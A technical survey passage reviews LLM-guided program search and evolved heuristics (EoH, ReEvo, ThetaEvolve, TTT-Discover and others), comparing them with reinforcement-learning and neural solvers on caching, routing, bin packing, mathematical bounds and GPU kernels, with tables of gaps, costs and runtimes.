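PolicySmith offers the clearest evidence of how evolved heuristics perform on unseen traces. Dwivedula and colleagues evolved each heuristic on one trace and tested it on the others in the same collection. The most successful heuristic beat every standard policy on 64% of the traces from Microsoft servers, and the least successful did so on 21%. In the larger CloudPhysics collection, the figures were 48% and 14%. They conclude that the heuristics don't overfit to a single trace. That is fair for the better ones, but a user can't know in advance whether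 a search will produce one of those. GDSF, a rule from 1998, also had a better average than any of the evolved heuristics in both collections.

PolicySmith is meant to specialize, so some loss on other workloads is acceptable as long as the incoming requests stay similar. When they change, the user can run another search for about a dollar plus some processor time. PolicySmith relies on separate monitoring software to detect the change.

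The evidence from Berkeley is harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues warn that spot policies evolved on a single pattern of availability did worse on other workloads. To test this, they set aside 70% of the traces and ran the search with either all the remaining traces or only 3% of them. *Let the Barbarians In* describes the two sets of results as visually similar, with the evolved policy, Uniform Progress and the greedy rule in the same order. This result is mildly reassuring about the evolved policy but doesn't support the warning. A second experiment fits the warning better. Costs fell by 13.0% when the model was shown the five worst cases after each test, but by only 10.2% when it was shown a detailed report on every trace. Cheng and colleagues attribute the smaller saving to overfitting.

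Holding back traces doesn't help if the simulator is wrong. The transaction simulator assumes that every operation takes the same time, which isn't true of a real database, and the expert-placement simulator has only 168 lines of code. Cheng and colleagues recommend an evaluation cascade that ends on the real system, but realistic tests are slow. *AgentServeSim* (2026) evolves policies for running language-model agents in a detailed simulator, where a typical test takes 19 minutes, so testing fifty candidates one after another takes about 16 hours.

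Some newer systems use separate validation data. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolves policies for removing entries from the memory where a language model stores calculations for text it has already read. It tests the surviving policies on held-back parts of its benchmarks before the full evaluation. It also rejects any policy that doesn't keep exactly the permitted number of entries, so a program can't score well by keeping everything.

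For Pensieve's problem of choosing video quality, *ReForge* (2026) compares different ways of revising a policy. The main system uses a language model. One alternative refits a neural policy to all the collected data at each stage. This changes both the form of the policy and the way it uses the data, so either could explain a difference in results. Another alternative keeps the starting program, the form of the code and the checks, but makes random changes instead of using a language model. This measures the language model's contribution much more cleanly, and the Berkeley studies have no similar comparison.

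Few of these policies have run outside a simulator. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, a survey of this work and related systems, finds that only some of the projects report tests on a real cluster, and only AlphaEvolve reports use in production, in Google's Borg scheduler.

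## Routing and packing: neural solvers and language-model heuristics

Few of the searches on systems problems used a learned policy as their baseline. Route planning allows a more direct comparison because researchers have long trained neural networks for it and test them on standard sets of maps. Since 2023, they have also tested heuristics written by language models on the same kinds of maps.

### Tours and optimality gaps

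In the *travelling salesman problem*, a salesman has to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. With 20 cities there are about 60 quadrillion possible routes. *Vehicle routing* adds a depot and vehicles with limited space, so the planner also has to divide the customers among the vehicles.

The usual score is the *optimality gap*:

gap = (length of the tour − length of the shortest tour) / (length of the shortest tour).

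Suppose four cities lie at the corners of a 3 km by 4 km rectangle. A tour around the edge is 14 km long. A tour that uses both diagonals and the two short sides is 5 + 3 + 5 + 3 = 16 km long, a gap of 2/14, or about 14%.

A *local search* improves a tour through small changes. One standard change, called 2-opt, removes two roads and reconnects the pieces the other way. In this example, replacing the two diagonals gives the shortest tour in one swap. But on a large map, 2-opt usually gets stuck at a tour that no single swap can shorten, although shorter tours exist.

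The standard to beat is software that experts have refined for decades. Concorde finds the shortest tour and proves it is optimal. LKH-3 is a heuristic that uses more elaborate exchanges of roads. HGS, a common standard for vehicle routing, combines a genetic algorithm with local search.

### Neural solvers

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, trained a network called the attention model to build a tour one city at a time. The first part of the network turns each city's coordinates into a list of 128 numbers, then adjusts each list to account for the other cities. The second part combines a summary of the whole map with the lists for the first and latest cities, and gives each unvisited city a probability of being chosen next. Visited cities get a probability of zero, so the network can't produce an invalid tour.

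Training uses REINFORCE, as in the three-job example. Some maps need longer tours than others, so a tour's length alone doesn't show whether the network chose well. Kool and colleagues therefore compare each sampled tour with the one that the best network so far builds on the same map by always taking the most probable city. If that network's tour is 8.1 long and the sampled tour is 7.9, the update makes the sampled choices more likely. Training for 100-city maps used 128 million random maps and took about 46 hours on two GPUs.

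*POMO* (2020) uses a simpler comparison. Since a tour is a loop, it can start at any city, so POMO builds many tours of the same map from different starting cities and compares each tour's length with the average. If four tours have lengths of 7.8, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.1, the average is 8.0, so the update favors the choices in the first tour and discourages those in the last two. Researchers still use this method. *Cluster-Aware Attention-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pickup and Delivery Problems* (2026) uses it to train a new network for routes where a vehicle both collects and delivers goods.

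Kool and colleagues wanted a single method that could learn several routing problems with the same settings, including problems that have no good heuristic yet. They were not trying to beat Concorde, and people now justify program search in much the same way.

Neural solvers have trouble with maps that differ from their training data. *Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) reports that POMO had an average gap of 1.07% on random maps with 100 cities. On two maps from TSPLIB, a standard collection, its gaps were 13.7% with 127 cities and 17.3% with 198. The attention model's tour of the 198-city map was almost five times as long as the shortest tour. Neural solvers also have trouble with larger random maps. *ReEvo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a gap of 52% for POMO on those with 1,000 cities.

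### Evolution of Heuristics

Liu and colleagues' system, also called Evolution of Heuristics or EoH, uses a language model to write one function inside a classical method, *guided local search*. This method first runs an ordinary local search until it gets stuck. It then alters the table of distances to make the current tour look worse, and the local search continues with the altered table. The original version from the 1990s penalizes the roads with the highest value of

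length / (1 + number of earlier penalties).

EoH evolves the function that alters the table of distances. The function takes the distances, the current tour and a count of how often earlier alterations involved each road, and it returns a new table. The local search stays fixed and uses 2-opt and a move that shifts one city to another place in the tour.

The published function lengthens the roads on the current tour. The increase is partly random, and it is larger for long roads and smaller for roads with a high count. The test cities lie in a unit square, so no true distance exceeds 1.42. If the average distance is 0.5, the function lengthens a road with a count of zero from 0.1 to about 2.5. Every alternative road then looks shorter, so the local search moves away from the current tour.

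Each candidate in EoH consists of code and a "thought", a short plain-language description of the idea, which the model writes first. Two of EoH's five prompts show the model several parents. One asks for a heuristic as different from them as possible, and the other asks for a new heuristic based on an idea they share. The remaining three ask the model to improve a single parent, change its numerical settings, or remove its redundant parts.

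For the travelling salesman problem, EoH kept ten heuristics and ran for 20 generations. It used each of five prompts ten times per generation, for a total of 1,000 model calls. For bin packing, it kept 20 heuristics and made 2,000 calls, compared with about a million for FunSearch. EoH used GPT-3.5 Turbo for both problems. It also favoured the best heuristics much less strongly than FunSearch did when selecting parents. With 20 heuristics, the best is less than twice as likely as the worst to be chosen.

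The thoughts seem to have mattered a good deal. In three bin packing runs, EoH's rules used on average 0.66% more bins than a theoretical minimum. The excess was 2.57% without thoughts and 2.13% with thoughts but no parent code in the prompts. Taking the best of 10,000 independent samples from the same model gave 2.44%, so evolving code without thoughts was no better than sampling here. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) found that seven of ten search loops failed to beat repeated sampling on a biology problem. Newer models often reason in words before they write code, so a separate thought may help them less.

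### ReEvo's written reflections

ReEvo gives the language model two roles, one writing heuristics and the other commenting on them. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks pairs of working heuristics with different scores.
2. The commenting model sees which of the two did better and writes a hint.
3. The writing model combines the pair, using the hint.
4. The commenting model merges the new hints with those from earlier rounds.
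5. The writing model uses these accumulated hints to produce variations on the best heuristic so far.

Ye and colleagues call the hints "verbal gradients" because each one suggests a direction for the next change. Unlike a policy gradient, which is calculated from the rewards, a hint is only the model's guess at why one heuristic beat another.

In one experiment, ReEvo wrote a rule that builds a tour one city at a time, with no local search. On 21 TSPLIB maps, its tours averaged 14.6% longer than optimal, compared with 25.4% for always going to the nearest city and 16.7% for an older rule from genetic programming. The language model thus improved on random mutation, but ReEvo got well below 1% only when it wrote part of a stronger solver.

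### Comparing gaps and running times

Liu and colleagues tested EoH on 1,000 random maps with 100 cities. This table gives some of their results.

| Method | How it chooses | Average gap | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde | exact, hand-written | 0% | 0.22 |
| LKH-3 | hand-written | 0.011% | 0.12 |
| Attention model | reinforcement learning | 2.368% | 0.36 |
| POMO | reinforcement learning | 1.070% | not given |
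| POMO, eight versions of each map | reinforcement learning | 0.140% | not given |
| Guided local search | hand-written | 0.659% | 0.68 |
| NeuralGLS | guided local search with a neural network | 0.470% | 10.02 |
| KGLS | guided local search with expert knowledge | 0.035% | 7.47 |
| EoH | guided local search with an evolved function | 0.025% | 4.51 |

EoH did better than the neural solvers, but LKH-3's gap was less than half of EoH's, and it ran about 38 times as fast. Concorde found the shortest tours in a twentieth of EoH's time. Some of the speed difference arises because EoH's solver is written in Python and the other two in C. Even so, a company with maps of this size would have no reason to replace LKH-3 or Concorde with EoH.

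EoH's lead over POMO is also weak evidence for program search, because KGLS has the same lead without a language model. NeuralGLS is a better comparison, since it uses a neural network roughly where EoH uses evolved code. EoH's evolved function did much better in less time. However, Liu and colleagues took their NeuralGLS figures from the NeuralGLS paper, and that network learned from solved examples, not by reinforcement learning.

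On 29 TSPLIB maps, the average gap was 0.28% for EoH, 0.36% for KGLS and 2.02% for POMO. Both the evolved function (EoH) and the hand-written rule (KGLS) therefore performed far better on unfamiliar maps than the network (POMO). EoH found a shorter tour than KGLS on 11 maps and a longer one on five, and they tied on the rest.

Ye and colleagues put an evolved penalty rule inside KGLS. On random maps with 200 cities, this reduced the gap from 0.284% to 0.216% in the same 2.5 seconds, which would shorten a 1,000 km tour by about 700 meters. EoH had a gap of 0.338% after 17.5 seconds. NeuOpt, a network trained by reinforcement learning to improve existing tours, had a gap of 0.403% after 4.8 seconds per map, though it solved all the maps in one batch.

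The two papers also report different results for KGLS without evolved code. With 100 cities, Ye and colleagues' version had a gap of 0.002% after 1.55 seconds, while Liu and colleagues' version had a gap of 0.035% after 7.47 seconds. The random maps and computers may have differed, but better programming of the fixed part can evidently matter more than a new penalty rule, and most of the quality of ReEvo's final result comes from KGLS.

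*Ant colony optimization* allows a closer comparison with reinforcement learning. In this method, many simulated ants build solutions by choosing each step at random, favoring steps that worked well for earlier ants and steps that a heuristic rates as promising. DeepACO trains a neural network by reinforcement learning to supply these ratings, and ReEvo evolves a function for the same purpose. Ye and colleagues tested both on five problems, including vehicle routing and bin packing. On three of them, ReEvo's function did better even at the problem size DeepACO had trained on. Its lead grew as the problems became less like DeepACO's training data.

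Here the surrounding method is the same, so the result is better evidence for comparing the two ways of designing a heuristic. It doesn't show that either solver is competitive in practice, because the vehicle routing test compared ant colony programs with each other and not with HGS.

Program search systems built for other purposes can also design these heuristics. In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) tested their general system on the same three problems as EoH, with the same number of model calls but a newer model. On 100-city maps, its best run had a gap of 0.040% and its average was 0.101%, compared with EoH's 0.025%. In factory scheduling, its best run matched EoH's average gap of 0.23%.

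In bin packing, CodeEvolve's rules wasted more space than EoH's in bins of capacity 100 but almost none in bins of capacity 500. Its best run with 1,000 items matched the theoretical minimum. A rule that places each item without information about later ones would be unlikely to do this unless the items were small compared with the bins, so the two papers' tests may not have been equally hard.

### Evolved code inside neural solvers

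A language model can also improve a neural solver without retraining it. When a network such as POMO works on a map much larger than those it trained on, its attention spreads over too many cities. Other researchers had corrected this with a hand-designed term that favors nearby cities. Ye and colleagues used ReEvo to generate the formula for that term instead.

The evolved formula cut POMO's gap on 1,000-city maps from 52% to 29%. It cut the gap for LEHD, a network that already performed well on large maps, only from 3.2% to 3.0%. The formula adds negligible computation. On a vehicle routing problem with 1,000 customers, LEHD took 50.0 seconds with it and 49.8 seconds without it.

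The improved POMO still relies mainly on reinforcement learning, since its trained weights are unchanged. A 29% gap is also a poor result, because always going to the nearest city gave gaps of 22% to 25% on four TSPLIB maps with more than 1,500 cities. The better network made a far larger difference than the evolved formula did.

### Evolving several parts together

EoH and ReEvo mostly evolve one function at a time. *Ballad* (2026) still uses tasks of this kind, such as evolving a rule that picks the next city in an unfinished tour. But the best penalty rule, for example, may depend on the other parts of the solver, so a search that holds those parts fixed can miss a better combination.

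*MuEvo* (2026) keeps ReEvo's reflections but evolves several components of a complete solver together. *LLM-Driven Joint Evolution of Coupled Heuristics Components for Routing Optimization* (2026) evolves components of guided local search together and scores each candidate on only five training maps. It presents this as more efficient, but with so few maps a candidate can more easily score well through luck or overfitting. According to the overview *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (2026), generated heuristics are still sensitive to the scoring function and the environment in which they run.

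### Bin packing rules on unfamiliar data

In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested how well evolved rules generalize. They compared three bin packing rules from FunSearch and two from EoH's designers with five hand-written rules on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. Most of the datasets came from research on packing with all items known in advance, so Sim and colleagues shuffled the items to create an online problem.

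Best fit, which puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it, ranked first overall and lost on only two datasets. The FunSearch rule trained on the OR library ranked second, EoH's main rule eighth, and FunSearch's rule for Weibull data last. In FunSearch's largest Weibull test, the Weibull rule had used only 0.03% more bins than the theoretical minimum. On the new datasets, it used 113% more than the minimum on average, compared with about 6% for best fit.

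The evolved rules did win on some data. One FunSearch rule was best on a dataset of 720 problems, and a rule from EoH's designers was best on a Weibull dataset with a million items per problem. The second result is surprising because that rule was evolved without thoughts, and Liu and colleagues had found it far worse than EoH's main rule.

Sim and colleagues also used an autotuner to adjust the numbers in the evolved rules, which hardly changed the results. They suggest that no amount of tuning would make such specialized rules work on other kinds of data. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they tuned the rules on the same kinds of data used to evolve them. Tuning a rule on each new dataset would have been a better test.

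*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) explains why the evolved rules perform well on their original data. FunSearch's rule for the OR library avoids small gaps. In its training data, bins hold 150 units and items range from 20 to 100, so a bin with fewer than 20 units left can never take another item. The rule places an item in an existing bin only if that would leave at most seven units or more than 21, and otherwise opens a new bin.

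This keeps more bins open, which helps only if enough items arrive to fill them. Best fit did better than the evolved rule when there were fewer than 90 items. The advantage also disappears if small items are common, since they can fill the gaps that the rule avoids leaving.

Herrmann and Pallez turned this idea into a rule with two numbers, *a* and *b*. An item goes into the best-fitting bin if at most *a* units would remain there. Otherwise, it goes into a bin that would have at least *b* units left, or into a new bin if there is none. With *a* = 5 and *b* = 24, the rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's on the data just described. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 21, it used 0.12% fewer than FunSearch's Weibull rule and 0.15% fewer than EoH's on the Weibull data. Trying out values for *a* and *b* took a few minutes on a laptop.

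This rule isn't more general when its two numbers are fixed. Herrmann and Pallez chose new values for each kind of data, and the rule can also do badly when there are few items. They acknowledge that knowing best fit could be beaten may have helped them find the rule. That knowledge came from FunSearch, even though a person tuning two numbers could then do slightly better than its evolved code.

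## Training the proposer with reinforcement learning

In nearly all the searches described so far, earlier programs and their scores influenced the proposer only through its prompts, and its weights stayed the same. Since 2025, several groups have also used the scores to update the model's weights during the search. They call this *test-time training*, because the model learns from the same problem it is trying to solve. It is reinforcement learning with the language model as the policy, the prompt as the state, a program as the action and the evaluator's score as the reward.

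### One update from four candidates

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares candidates the model wrote for the same prompt. Suppose the task is to pack 26 circles into a square, and a program's score is the sum of the circles' radii. The proposer writes four new versions of a parent program, which score 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, 2.3, from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, 0.224. The candidates' *advantages* are therefore −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

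The update makes every token of the two better programs more likely and every token of the two worse ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. It works like REINFORCE in the three-job example, with the group mean as the average reward. If the model simply picked one of the four programs, each with a probability of 25%, a single update with a learning rate of 1 would change the probabilities to 17.3%, 21.7%, 27.1% and 33.9%. A real update is much smaller and also changes the probabilities of other programs that contain similar code. If all four candidates had scored the same, the advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

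Training can also teach the model to copy the parent program. Most changes to a nearly record-breaking program make it worse, so returning it unchanged is the safest way to get a high reward. ThetaEvolve therefore gives a score of −0.3 to any program that is identical, ignoring comments, to one already in the database, which is lower than the −0.2 it gives a program that crashes.

### Rewarding the best candidate

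Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which makes sense for a policy that will make many decisions, but a search needs only one excellent program. Suppose one model always packs circles whose radii total 2.50, while another fails 99% of the time and reaches 2.64, which would be a new record, the other 1%. The first has a far higher average, but in 512 attempts the second has a 99.4% chance of reaching 2.64 at least once.

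Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed the objective for this reason. Their system, TTT-Discover, maximizes

*J* = log E[*e*^(*βR*)],

where *R* is the reward and E is the average over the programs the model might write. When *β* is close to zero, this ranks models by their average reward. As *β* grows, the highest rewards dominate. For the two models above, *β* = 7 gives 17.5 for the safe one and 13.9 for the risky one, but *β* = 50 gives 125 and 127.4.

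A candidate's advantage becomes its weight, *e*^(*βR*), divided by the group's average weight, minus 1. (The full method also penalizes drifting too far from the original model.) In the group of four, a *β* of 6.93 multiplies the weight by four for every extra 0.2 in the score, so the candidates have weights of 1, 4, 16 and 64, with an average of 21.25.

| Score | GRPO advantage | Probability after update | TTT-Discover advantage | Probability after update |
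|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −1.34 | 17.3% | −0.95 | 18.8% |
| 2.2 | −0.45 | 21.7% | −0.81 | 19.4% |
| 2.4 | +0.45 | 27.1% | −0.25 | 22.4% |
| 2.6 | +1.34 | 33.9% | +2.01 | 39.4% |

The program that scored 2.4 was better than average, but the new objective makes it less likely because a better one exists. Late in a search, scores may be as close as 2.6350 and 2.6358, and a *β* of 7 would give them nearly equal weights. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts *β* for each group to control how strongly the weights favor the best candidates.

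It also chooses parent programs with a formula much like the one in AlphaTensor's tree search, with *Q* defined as the best score among the programs written from a given parent.

### Small models with and without training

In *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025), Surina, Mansouri and colleagues had already combined training with a search like FunSearch's. Their system, EvoTune, pairs a better program with a worse one from the same prompt and trains the model to prefer the better one, a method called DPO. They tested three small open models on bin packing, the travelling salesman problem and *flatpack*, in which a program fits small blocks onto a grid. Each search sampled 22,400 programs and ran ten times with training and ten times without.

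The table shows how much training reduced the average optimality gap of the 50 best programs on new problems.

| Model | Bin packing | Travelling salesman | Flatpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 15% | 0.2% | 15% |
| Granite 3.1, 2 billion | 5% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini, 3.8 billion | 12% | 1.4% | 8% |

Training helped in all nine cases. The gains for the travelling salesman problem are probably small because the evolved function is only one part of guided local search, and the rest of the algorithm does most of the optimization. The choice of model could matter more than training, since Granite without training did better on bin packing than Llama with it.

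In the comparison, both methods used the same number of samples, so the trained runs used more computation. But on new bin packing problems, the trained Llama model did better after 16,000 samples than the untrained one did after 22,400. Training would therefore save computation there if it used less than writing and testing 6,400 more programs would.

Wang and colleagues also ran a longer search without training the model. Each ThetaEvolve step produces 512 programs. In the last column below, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model ran for three times as many steps as the trained one, and the untrained 8-billion-parameter model ran for about 50% more steps than its trained version. All figures are averages of three runs.

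| Task | Parameters | Trained | Untrained, same steps | Untrained, more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 1.5 billion | 2.3498 | 2.0265 | 2.0991 |
| | 8 billion | 2.63598 | 2.63542 | 2.63595 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5 billion | 1.6412 | 1.6831 | 1.6766 |
| | 8 billion | 1.5210 | 1.5498 | 1.5491 |
| Hadamard matrix (higher) | 1.5 billion | 0.4808 | 0.3264 | 0.4920 |
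| | 8 billion | 0.5696 | 0.5500 | 0.5515 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 8 billion | 0.9444 | 0.9411 | 0.9418 |

The goal in the autocorrelation problems is to find a function that maximizes or minimizes some measure of its overlap with shifted copies of itself. The Hadamard task is to fill a 29×29 matrix with +1s and −1s so that its determinant is as large as possible.

Trained models did better than untrained ones in every comparison at equal steps. With three times as many steps, the small untrained model did better on average on the Hadamard task, but a trained model still produced the best single run.

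ThetaEvolve reports that an 8-billion-parameter model beat AlphaEvolve, which used much larger Gemini models. In circle packing, the model did so with or without training. Assumpção and colleagues also beat AlphaEvolve's published circle-packing scores with an untrained open model of 30 billion parameters, so results on that task are weak evidence about whether training helps. On the first autocorrelation inequality, where lower is better, ThetaEvolve improved AlphaEvolve's bound from 1.50316 to 1.50313, but only by starting from AlphaEvolve's solution. The model reached 1.5068 when it started from the same initial program as AlphaEvolve.

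### A larger model and a GPU kernel

TTT-Discover trains gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. To save computation, it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. A run consists of 50 updates with 512 programs each, 25,600 in total, and costs about $500 on a commercial training service.

One of its tasks is a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, which is to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two sets of *n* numbers so that no difference between a number in one set and a number in the other occurs too often. For the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce four different differences. The open question is how small the count of the most common difference can be, as a share of *n*, when *n* is very large.

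The table compares TTT-Discover with two untrained methods that used the same model and number of samples, and with the best earlier result.

| Task | Independent samples | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem (lower is better) | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 | 0.380924, AlphaEvolve |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 | 1.50314, ThetaEvolve |
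| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 | 0.9610, AlphaEvolve |
| TriMul kernel on an H100, microseconds (lower) | 5,390 | not given | 1,161 | 1,371, a person |
| Programming contest on fishing nets (higher) | 554,171 | not given | 567,062 | 566,997, a person |
| Removing noise from cell data (higher) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.64, a standard method |

A trained open model could therefore match or beat the best results from closed frontier models on several of these problems. The comparison with OpenEvolve is less clear because its long prompts left the model too little room to finish many of its answers. On the Erdős problem, independent samples from the untrained model already beat AlphaEvolve, so some of the progress came from a newer model. On the cell data, training added almost nothing to OpenEvolve's result.

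TriMul, a matrix operation from the protein-folding system AlphaFold, was the subject of a public kernel-writing competition. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used it to test the parts of their method separately. The times below come from their own evaluator, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Training objective | Builds on earlier kernels | Fastest kernel, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| No training | no | 5,352 |
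| Average reward | no | 5,329 |
| TTT-Discover's objective | no | 5,274 |
| No training | yes | 2,061 |
| Average reward | yes | 1,986 |
| TTT-Discover's objective, fixed *β* | yes | 1,484 |
| TTT-Discover's objective, adjusted *β* | yes | 1,203 |

Building on earlier kernels made the largest difference, and no form of training helped much without it. When the search did build on earlier kernels, ordinary training reduced the kernel's runtime by only 4% compared with no training, while the objective that favors the best candidate reduced it by 42%. This is the clearest evidence for changing the objective, although it covers only one kernel. Wang and colleagues also found that a model trained only on attempts starting from the initial program did worse than an untrained model searching with a database.

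The winning TriMul kernel fuses many small operations and leaves the large matrix multiplications to NVIDIA's library, with numbers stored in a 16-bit format. The competition's organizers said the best human entries used a similar strategy but fused fewer operations. They warned that the 16-bit format could cause numerical problems in a full application. The evaluator measured speed only on H100 chips, but the kernel also beat the human entries on three other types of GPU. On a second competition kernel, from DeepSeek's software for running language models, TTT-Discover did not beat the best human entry.

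One model was trained specifically for the TriMul competition, whereas Kevin-32B, the reinforcement-trained model in the earlier comparison with Sakana's search, learned to write kernels in general. General training probably suits a company with hundreds of kernels to write, while spending $500 on one kernel makes sense only if that kernel runs often enough to justify the expense.

### Better search without training

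An engineer could also put the extra computation into a better untrained search, or use a stronger model. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*. They trained no model, despite the word "reinforced" in the title. They ran OpenEvolve with a mix of Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Claude models, and designed a reward only to score the programs.

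A Zarankiewicz number is the largest number of ones that a grid of zeros and ones can contain without a given number of rows and columns meeting only in ones. For example, a 3×3 grid can hold six ones before two rows and two columns must meet in four ones. For the version with three rows and three columns, the search found grids that settle three previously unknown values, including 116 ones in an 11×21 grid. It also gave lower bounds for 41 other sizes. Each size cost $15 to $30. However, the search found the right number for only four of seven sizes with known answers, so some of the new lower bounds may be well below the true values. Nobody has trained a model on this problem for comparison.

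*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares trained and untrained methods using the same Qwen3 models and averages three runs of each. The strongest untrained method, SimpleTES, keeps several separate lines of attempts and reuses their histories. With 8 billion parameters and the same number of samples, TTT-Discover, a trained method, did slightly better than SimpleTES on all six mathematical tasks but worse on the cell data. With 14 billion parameters, it did better on five of the six mathematical tasks and on the cell data.

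The training method also matters. ThetaEvolve, which trains with GRPO, did worse than every untrained method, including independent sampling, on four of the six mathematical tasks at 14 billion parameters.

*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case against training. Its system, TTME, leaves the weights unchanged and has the model keep written notes on its search. One set records practical lessons, such as what made programs fail, and the other describes ideas behind edits that raised the score. For half of the new candidates, the model first picks an idea from these notes and works out how to apply it to the parent program.

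Liu and colleagues replaced training with these notes in the search loops of TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve. The untrained versions beat the published results of the trained ones on all five mathematical tasks tested, in nine combinations of task and model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, TTME needed 83% to 85% less computation than training. On the first autocorrelation inequality, the run took 5.4 hours instead of 11.8, not counting the time to evaluate programs.

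The margins are small, and the training scores come from the original papers, not new runs. The ThetaEvolve comparison uses one TTME run but the best of three trained runs, which if anything favors training. Without notes, the untrained model beat the trained one in only two of the nine comparisons. Training therefore seems to improve on plain search, but written notes may achieve as much with less computation. On the two tasks where Liu and colleagues combined training with notes, scores were worse than with notes alone.

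### Keeping the programs varied

Training can reduce the variety of programs available to the search. If an unusual program scores badly, each update makes the model less likely to write similar ones, including any that might have scored well after a few improvements. Islands and MAP-Elites protect unusual programs in the database, but they can't make the model write more of them.

Surina and colleagues tried to prevent this loss by limiting how far the trained model may move from the original. How well this works depends on the measure used. Suppose the original model uses an unusual approach in 10% of its programs, and training cuts this to 0.1%. The *reverse* KL divergence, the usual measure, is then 0.10. If the share falls further, to 0.001%, it rises only to 0.11, so it does almost nothing to stop the approach from disappearing. The *forward* KL divergence rises from 0.37 to 0.83 over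 the same drop, so it discourages the loss much more strongly. In their bin packing test, searches using forward KL found better programs and more distinct scores than those using reverse KL. With forward KL, trained searches also found more distinct scores than untrained ones on all the tasks, so training doesn't have to reduce variety.

Feng and colleagues measured how varied the programs were during TTT-Discover's runs by comparing their code length, number of lines and characters used. In circle packing, this measure fell from 294 early in training to 158 in the third quarter, then recovered to 250. On the Erdős problem, it fell to 206 but ended above its starting level. The measure is rough because two programs can look different and still use the same idea.

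Feng and colleagues' own system, CURIO, adds a reward for curiosity. A small network predicts how the language model's internal state will change with each token. A token usually earns a bonus if the prediction is poor and the token was not the model's most likely choice. With a 235-billion-parameter model, this raised the Hadamard score from 0.785 to 0.928, but the gains on the other mathematical tasks were small or zero. On some tasks, too large a bonus gave worse results than no bonus. CURIO's programs were also more varied by the same rough measure, though Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the ideas behind the programs were more varied.

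### One model for each problem

Training the proposer on one evaluator means that each new problem needs its own training run and its own set of weights. This is part of what made purpose-built RL optimizers resource-intensive. Before language models, researchers similarly trained neural solvers on a single routing problem to improve its solution.

Training the proposer also brings back some of the reward design. ThetaEvolve rescales the scores of some tasks between a lower and an upper limit and can raise the result to a power, so that small gains near the record earn more. On the third autocorrelation inequality, with settings that worked for the 8-billion-parameter model, the smaller model's best trained run did worse than its best untrained run. Wang and colleagues recommend first running the search without training to see what range of scores to expect, so an engineer may need two searches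 for one problem.

Even so, these systems need much less problem-specific engineering than AlphaTensor, whose network accepted only three-dimensional arrays of numbers as input. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used almost the same training settings for mathematics, kernels, programming contests and cell data. For each problem, they mainly supplied a description, an evaluator and a starting point. The result is still a program, which engineers can run without the trained model.

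A model trained with one evaluator may also be useful with others. Wang and colleagues applied a small model trained on circle packing to tasks it had not seen, without further training. On average it did better than the original model, and it often did as well as a model trained on those tasks. It had apparently learned something general about improving programs. It had learned more than the correct format for edits, because rewarding the format alone gave no improvement over search with the untrained model.

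That transfer suggests that a proposer could be trained once and used on many problems. *HarnessTTT* (2026) describes one example, the Finch models, which were trained on records of past searches across different tasks. If such a model works well on new problems, its users can again write an evaluator and run the search without training a model for each one.

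## Where program search won, where it did not, and why

Program search has competed with older methods on eight kinds of problem. Displacing an older method can mean scoring better on the same problem, replacing it in production, or needing less engineering work for each new problem. The last column of the table shows which of these the evidence supports.

| Problem | Older method | What program search delivered | Same test? | What holds |
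|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | AlphaTensor, by reinforcement learning | 48 multiplications instead of 49 for 4×4 matrices, and as few or fewer on other sizes | Same sizes, but three years apart and with different permitted numbers | Better score, less work |
| Short sorting routines | AlphaDev, by reinforcement learning | No full search, but GPT-4 found one saving after a hint | No | None |
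| Google's data-center scheduler | A handwritten heuristic, with reinforcement learning as the rejected alternative | A function that frees 0.7% of computing capacity | Google claims a win over reinforcement learning without figures | Production, but in place of the heuristic |
| Chip design | PrefixRL and AlphaChip, by reinforcement learning | Unneeded bits removed from one TPU circuit | No | None |
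| GPU and TPU kernels | Autotuners and learned cost models | A Gemini kernel 23% faster than with the experts' heuristic | Rarely | Production and less work, but in place of experts' code |
| Inlining in LLVM | MLGO's neural network | Programs 8.79% smaller, against 8.52% for the network | Yes, but the network was two years old | Less work, with about equal scores |
| Caching, cloud and database policies | Mostly handwritten rules | Better results than human baselines on five of ten Berkeley problems | Rarely against a learned policy | Less work, probably |
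| Routing and packing | Neural solvers such as POMO and DeepACO | Shorter tours than the neural solvers found, but longer than LKH-3's | Yes | Better score than neural solvers only |

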